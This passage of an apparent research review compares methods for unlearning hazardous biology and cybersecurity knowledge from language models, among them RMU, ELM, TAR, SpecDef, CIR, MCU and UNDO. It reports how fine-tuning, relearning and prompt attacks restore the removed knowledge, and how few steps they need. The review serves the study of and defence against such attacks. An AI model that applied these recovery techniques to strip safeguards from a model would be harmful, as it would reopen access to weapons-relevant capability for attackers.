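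Che and colleagues saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and reported the one with the best unlearning score. With $M$ for the original model and $M'$ for the unlearned one, the score is

$$S = \frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-W(\text{random})}.$$

$W$ is WMDP-Bio accuracy. $U$ measures usefulness, with half the weight on MT-Bench and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, another multiple-choice test. A method that lowered $W$ to chance and changed nothing else would score 1.

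The table includes three methods not yet described. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, and trains the model to suppress it despite the perturbations. Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breaking, pushes activations on hazardous text towards a direction at right angles to their original one. PB&J uses projections of the activations. WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores are percentages.

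| Method | WMDP-Bio | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
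| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

ELM had nearly the best unlearning score but was the least durable. After tampering, it scored 71%, the same as the original model under the same treatment. RMU held up somewhat better, at 57%. ELM was also the most vulnerable to prompt attacks, which fits what Jang and colleagues found.

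The fine-tuning attacks were small, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The training text came from biology papers or Wikipedia, and there was too little of it to have taught the models the answers. ELM's own fine-tuning test, in which the score reached only 42.2%, had therefore greatly understated what an attacker could recover.

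TAR was the only method that tampering barely affected, but its MT-Bench score was 0.12. Che and colleagues found that it struggled to write fluently and therefore consider its resistance unremarkable. But damage to the model can't fully explain that resistance, because gradient difference left a model just as incoherent and tampering still brought it back to 67%. TAR's simulated attacks seem to add some resistance. However, sixteen steps is well within the 64 that TAR simulates during training, so this comparison was an easy test.

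The results also matter for companies that never release their weights. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks for 64 of 65 model versions. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 cases. A developer can therefore use a short fine-tuning run to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might bring out.

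### Models that never learned the material

A model that has truly lost some knowledge should behave like one that never had it. O'Brien and colleagues built such models for *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text on hazardous biology out of the training data. They trained these models from scratch, along with others on unfiltered data, all with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main training data, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

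The strictly filtered model still scored 39.9% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered one. Some relevant knowledge may have slipped past the filter, but the test also has shortcuts, such as always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the options without the questions, all three chose the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. On the remaining questions, the filtered model scored 34.7%. On a version of the test that rated each answer separately instead of showing the options together, the filtered model scored close to chance.

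This makes 25% a questionable target for unlearning. A model that never learned the subject can still score around 40% by exploiting how the questions are written. The unlearned models in Che and colleagues' comparison score well below that, so unlearning must also have disrupted their ability to take the test, and they do not closely resemble models that never learned the material.

Filtering withstood attack for much longer than any of the methods above. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from WMDP's biology forget set. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. However, they still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Filtering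 has to happen before a model is trained, so it cannot repair an existing one.

### Counting the steps to recovery

Che and colleagues measured how much capability their attacks recover within a fixed budget. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how long recovery takes. They trained each model until it reached 60% on WMDP-Bio, or for at most 510 steps, at five learning rates with three random seeds each. For the unlearning methods, they used publicly released models, including those from Che and colleagues. The table gives the average number of steps, or the final score in brackets where the model did not reach 60%.

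| Model | Score before | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Strictly filtered model | 40.8% | – | – | – | (47.6%) | 126 |

An attacker can choose the learning rate, so the fastest result in each row matters most. By that measure, ELM and RMU delayed the attack by 10 to 13 steps compared with a model that had no unlearning. The attack on TAR took 66 steps. At the lowest learning rate, TAR hardly changed in 510 steps, so a test at only that rate would have made it look secure. Gradient difference has no special protection against tampering, yet the attack on it took 50 steps at the highest rate. Sharpness-aware training helped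 NPO only slightly. At the four higher rates, the attack took between 43 and 73 steps with it and between 40 and 66 without it.

The step counts are a fair comparison of how quickly a WMDP score can rise, but weaker evidence about how much knowledge was left in each model, because the attack trains on WMDP questions. It uses 1,020 questions from the biology set and holds out another 255 for the test. The two sets overlap in content, and the training can also teach a model the test's shortcuts. Even the model with no unlearning started below the threshold, at 48.2%. The filtered model had resisted 10,000 steps of training on scientific text, but it reached the threshold after 126 steps of six questions each, before it had seen the whole training set once, so it probably learned more about answering WMDP questions than about biology.

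The paper gives the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in another, and the filtered model has a different architecture and training history from the rest, so small differences between rows mean little.

### SpecDef and the limits of slowing an attacker

Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), which makes fine-tuning fail without changing what the model does. Like BECON, it uses the fact that high curvature limits the size of a useful training step. If the maximum curvature is $L$, the largest safe learning rate is about $1/L$. When $L$ is high enough, an attacker's larger updates break the model and smaller ones have no numerical effect.

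SpecDef raises $L$ by multiplying the largest singular values of the weight matrices in a few layers by a factor $\alpha$. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef also adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most about one point, even when $\alpha$ was a billion.

With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ on an ELM model, every attack at all five learning rates broke the model within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defense, as Tamirisa and colleagues did with TAR. Rosati's group also tried optimizers that adapt to curvature. The most effective, Muon, sometimes overcame a factor of 1,000 but failed at 100,000.

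SpecDef removes no knowledge, and it worked about as well on a model with no unlearning. It also blocks all fine-tuning, including legitimate fine-tuning, which is a main reason for releasing weights. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions could block only selected kinds of training.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can undo this kind of slowing with resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. In their test on a model with 360 million weights, recovery required making the model roughly four to ten times larger, depending on $\alpha$. They argue that the limit applies to any defence that works only by slowing training, which seems to include BECON, published by Nguyen and colleagues nine months later. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental damage to a model's safeguards and for deterring attackers with little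 skill or money, but not for stopping a state that wants help with a weapon.

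## Selective updates, localized edits and distillation

TAR, BECON and SpecDef are all designed to obstruct the attacker's training. Other researchers argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because the update changes the wrong parts of the model, and that a more selective update would last longer.

### Editing where a model looks up facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with simple facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had found that a language model recalls such a fact in two stages. Early MLP modules (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the activations at the athlete's name. Later components carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Researchers usually locate a fact by finding the components that most affect the output,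 and these are mostly in the later stage. An edit there can block the answer but leave the sport in the activations.

Guo and colleagues therefore trained only the lookup modules. To locate them, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8. In one test, they tried to make the model forget the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. Training the lookup modules cut accuracy to 0.2% on the original prompt and 11.0% on multiple-choice questions. Training components chosen for their effect on the output cut accuracy to 0% on the original prompt but left it at 76.7% on multiple choice. Training the whole model gave 0% and 19.6%, so restricting the edit to the lookup modules was only modestly better.

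In the relearning test, models trained to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes were then retrained on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information returned after edits to the lookup modules, compared with up to 63% after edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. But training the whole model, or randomly chosen components, did nearly as well as training the lookup modules. The data also includes only three sports, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The 20% figure probably means that many of the false answers survived retraining, which is a weaker result than showing that the models had lost the true ones.

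On CounterFact, a collection of miscellaneous facts, no more than 7% returned under any version of the method. Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack was too weak to reveal differences between the versions. They did not test the method on WMDP. Many WMDP questions have no single subject like an athlete's name, so the lookup stage may be harder to find.

*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) tested a localized method called ALMPU (Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning) on WMDP. ALMPU extends RMU and works on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It freezes the model, gives every head a set of adjustable multipliers, and trains these to predict hazardous text better. It then targets the heads whose multipliers change most. Training then alternates between an RMU step and an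 adversarial step, which adds small vectors to the chosen heads' outputs and adjusts those vectors to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text. This is meant to make the unlearning hold even when something pushes those heads back towards their old behaviour.

On Zephyr-7B, ALMPU cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.6% to 29.9%. Retraining on ten samples from the forget set raised it to 33.3%, compared with 48.4% for RMU. After 50 samples, accuracy was 57.8% for ALMPU and 63.9% for RMU, so retraining had undone about four fifths of ALMPU's effect. The choice of heads does not seem to explain ALMPU's greater resistance. When Tian and Zhou perturbed every head in the layer, accuracy after 50 samples was 56.9%, slightly lower than with the selected heads, though unlearning was weaker before retraining. They report no MMLU scores, so the effect on general knowledge is unclear.

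### Why damage to shared representations is reversible

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, explain the problem differently. Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". An update could make "Paris" less likely by removing that fact, by removing the meaning of "capital", or by removing the model's knowledge that an answer should follow "is". An ordinary update does all three to some extent.

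They measured the overlap in Llama-3.2-1B by comparing the weight updates for different facts. The update that unlearned France's capital also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, compared with around 8% for more distant facts. These percentages measure how closely two updates align, not how much accuracy the model lost.

The overlap would explain why relearning is so easy. If unlearning a fact about a virus damages general biology concepts, the model can no longer produce the fact because it has lost concepts it needs. Almost any biology text uses the same concepts, so training on it repairs them, and the fact returns. Such training would not repair damage specific to that fact. This explanation fits the earlier finding by Łucki and colleagues that training on general biology papers restored an RMU model's score.

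Sondej and Yang also looked for the pattern in 50 unlearning runs. In each run they recorded the WMDP accuracy when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model. The attacks usually reversed the unlearning achieved after that point, but they never raised accuracy above the recorded level, so the earlier unlearning survived. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it may not carry over to other runs.

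### How CIR works

CIR removes the general part of each update before applying it. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix $W$ is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the activations entering the module, $g$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss at the module's output, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Any direction that $a$ or $g$ shares with other facts also ends up in the update. CIR filters out such directions as follows:

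1. It runs the model on the forget set and records $a$ and $g$ at each MLP module it will train. The first pass changes no weights.
2. It computes the mean of the recorded vectors and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. It treats the mean, the top 24 directions for activations and the top 36 for gradients as general.
3. On the next pass, it removes these directions from each new activation and gradient.
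4. It multiplies what remains to get the update, and applies it. After each pass it recomputes the general directions, because they drift as the model changes.

With $m$ for the mean scaled to length one and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ for the principal components, the third step is

$$a' = a-(a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i,$$

and likewise for $g$.

Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers, the first measuring how strongly a prompt asks for a capital and the second how strongly it concerns France. The France prompt has activation $(3,1)$ and the Spain prompt $(3,0)$. An ordinary update changes the weights in proportion to $(3,1)$. This lowers the response to the France prompt by $3\times3+1\times1=10$ units and to the Spain prompt by $3\times3+1\times0=9$, or 90% as much. If CIR removes the first direction, the update is proportional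 to $(0,1)$, which lowers the France response by 1 and leaves the Spain response unchanged. The filtered update is smaller, but Sondej and Yang rescale all updates to a fixed size.

The method assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact being unlearned. Sondej and Yang note that it suits individual facts but not tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may themselves be common to many texts.

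CIR can filter the updates from any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang use a loss they call MLP breaking, which applies circuit breaking to the outputs of individual MLP modules. Standard circuit breaking acts on the activations passed between layers, which mix the contributions of many modules.

### CIR's results and the "30 times" claims

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Unlearning stopped when the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. The attack followed Deeb and Roger's design, retraining the model on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and testing it on the other 20%. Each post-attack score therefore depends on only about 22 biology or 33 cybersecurity questions.

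According to the paper's abstract, CIR reduces post-attack accuracy over 30 times more than the best baseline, circuit breaking, while disrupting general performance 30 times less. The disruption figure comes from the stopping rules, which limited disruption to 0.1% for CIR and 3% for the baselines. Sondej and Yang gave the baselines the higher limit because none lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point at 0.1%.

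The accuracy figures, 30 for cybersecurity and 80 for biology, are ratios whose denominators are close to zero. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later reran CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* and found that it lowered post-attack biology accuracy from the original 64.0% to 29.7%, or about 34 points. A fall 80 times smaller would be less than half a point. If the baseline had achieved a two-point fall, the ratio would have been 17 with the same CIR result. The 34-point fall is impressive, but the ratios mostly reflect how little the baselines achieved.

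The choice of questions also favoured CIR. Sondej and Yang started from Deeb and Roger's set, kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, then dropped those on which the original model did worse than chance. They had GPT-4.1 write short sentences restating the fact behind each question, and used three per question as the forget set. CIR's forget set therefore covered exactly the facts in the test, whereas RMU's biology forget set consists of whole research papers. This fairly tests whether a chosen fact can be erased, but is much weaker evidence about removing a field of knowledge.

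CIR takes about two seconds per biology fact on one GPU. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that real protection would require orders of magnitude more facts, which experts would have to write down, and that publishing such a list would be a security risk. Real protection may also require repeating the unlearning in other languages. In the France example, the English update weakened the same fact 54% as strongly in German as in English, 16% as strongly in Russian and 4% as strongly in Portuguese.

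Xiao and colleagues also separated the effect of CIR from that of the loss. They used the same filtered questions and the same kind of forget text, so their results confirm that CIR works in this setting but don't show that it works more widely. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "SAM" is the sharpness-aware training described earlier, and MCU is the method Xiao and colleagues propose.

| Method | Biology before attack | Biology after attack | MMLU (biology run) | Cyber before attack | Cyber after attack | MMLU (cyber run) |
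|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0 | – | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9 | 31.4 | 64.9 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

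CIR preserved general knowledge with both losses, but made unlearning much more durable only with MLP breaking. With RMU, it improved post-attack accuracy by just two to four points. The RMU runs with CIR raised the WikiText loss by 0.6% to 1%, so their weak resistance to the attack fits the argument that disruption makes unlearning reversible. The cybersecurity run with SAM fits that argument less well, because it raised the loss by 0.5% yet resisted the attack better than CIR alone, which raised it by 0.1%.

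Training on retained text also matters. When Sondej and Yang left it out, accuracy after the attack was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity. They suspect that some of the recovery in cybersecurity comes from guessable questions. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, and in one of the rest, though there were only seven of those.

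### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues tried to explain more precisely why shared representations recover. They applied principal component analysis to the model's activations on the forget set and tracked each component through unlearning and relearning. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant components that accounted for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed over 90% of that change. Changes to the minor components were smaller but more resistant to relearning.

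Their explanation is that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set, so training on it produces strong, consistent gradients there. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change to component $k$ that $T$ steps of relearning reverse is

$$R_k \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When the attack has reversed 90% of the change to the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change to the second.

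By this formula alone, training for 100 times as many steps would also reverse 90% of the second change. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components encode details specific to individual texts, so the gradients from different texts tend to cancel and longer training on related facts may never restore those details. The derivation assumes that the weights move only slightly and that training affects all directions about equally, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

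MCU (Minor Component Unlearning) removes the mean and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss rewards changes only in what is left. CIR filters the update after the loss is computed, so a developer can use both methods.

MCU did little without CIR. Adding it to MLP breaking lowered post-attack accuracy from 58.8% to 57.5% in biology and from 55.8% to 52.0% in cybersecurity. Adding it to CIR lowered accuracy by a further 3.3 points in biology and 5.6 in cybersecurity. The biology test set has fewer than 30 questions, so 3.3 points is about one question, but the gains recurred on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and when Xiao and colleagues compared models with equal pre-attack accuracy. They describe SAM's benefits as inconsistent, but in cybersecurity CIR with SAM left accuracy lower than CIR with MCU did (28.5% versus 31.6%).

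Another attack trained the unlearned model's activations to match the original's. Accuracy with CIR and MCU stayed at 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. This is a useful stress test, but it requires the original model, and an attacker who has that has no need to attack the unlearned one.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

CIR and MCU leave most of the original weights in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that keeping those weights is the problem. They use distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's next-token probabilities.

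Lee and colleagues first experimented with small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In one experiment, the knowledge to remove was Korean, and the teacher was a model that had never been trained on it. They trained two students to match the teacher, one that had already learned Korean and one that was randomly initialised. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the teacher. When both students were then trained on Korean, the first relearned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the teacher. Matching the behaviour of a model that never had the knowledge is therefore not enough to remove it from the weights.

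Distilling an unlearned model into a random network would avoid this, but costs about as much as training from scratch. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper compromise. It suppresses the knowledge with an existing method, damages a copy of the suppressed model, and then repairs the copy by distillation from the undamaged one. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

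where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. More damage removes more of what the suppression left behind, but takes longer to repair. On the small models, the strongest setting matched retraining on filtered data for 60–80% of the computing cost.

For WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. They first suppressed the knowledge with either RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to give all next tokens equal probability on hazardous text. They ran several kinds of relearning attack for up to 500 steps and judged each model by the most successful attack. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity with either suppression method. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

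UNDO also lowered MMLU by about 5 points, so its balance of robustness and general knowledge was similar to that of SAM and RepNoise, without the clear advantage it had on the small models. Each WMDP run took about seven hours on one data-centre GPU and used 300 million tokens for distillation, or 0.015% of the amount used to train Gemma. That was too little to repair heavier damage. MMLU fell from 55% to 37% at $\alpha=0.35$, and to 25%, the level of random guessing, at $\alpha=0.6$.

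Lee and colleagues expect a developer with more compute and the original training data to do better. On the small models, repairing damage at $\alpha=0.6$ took 20–35% of the original training data. For Gemma, even 20% would be 400 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could unlearn the large model first at little extra cost. However, Lee and colleagues tested distillation into a fresh network only on models with at most 300 million weights.
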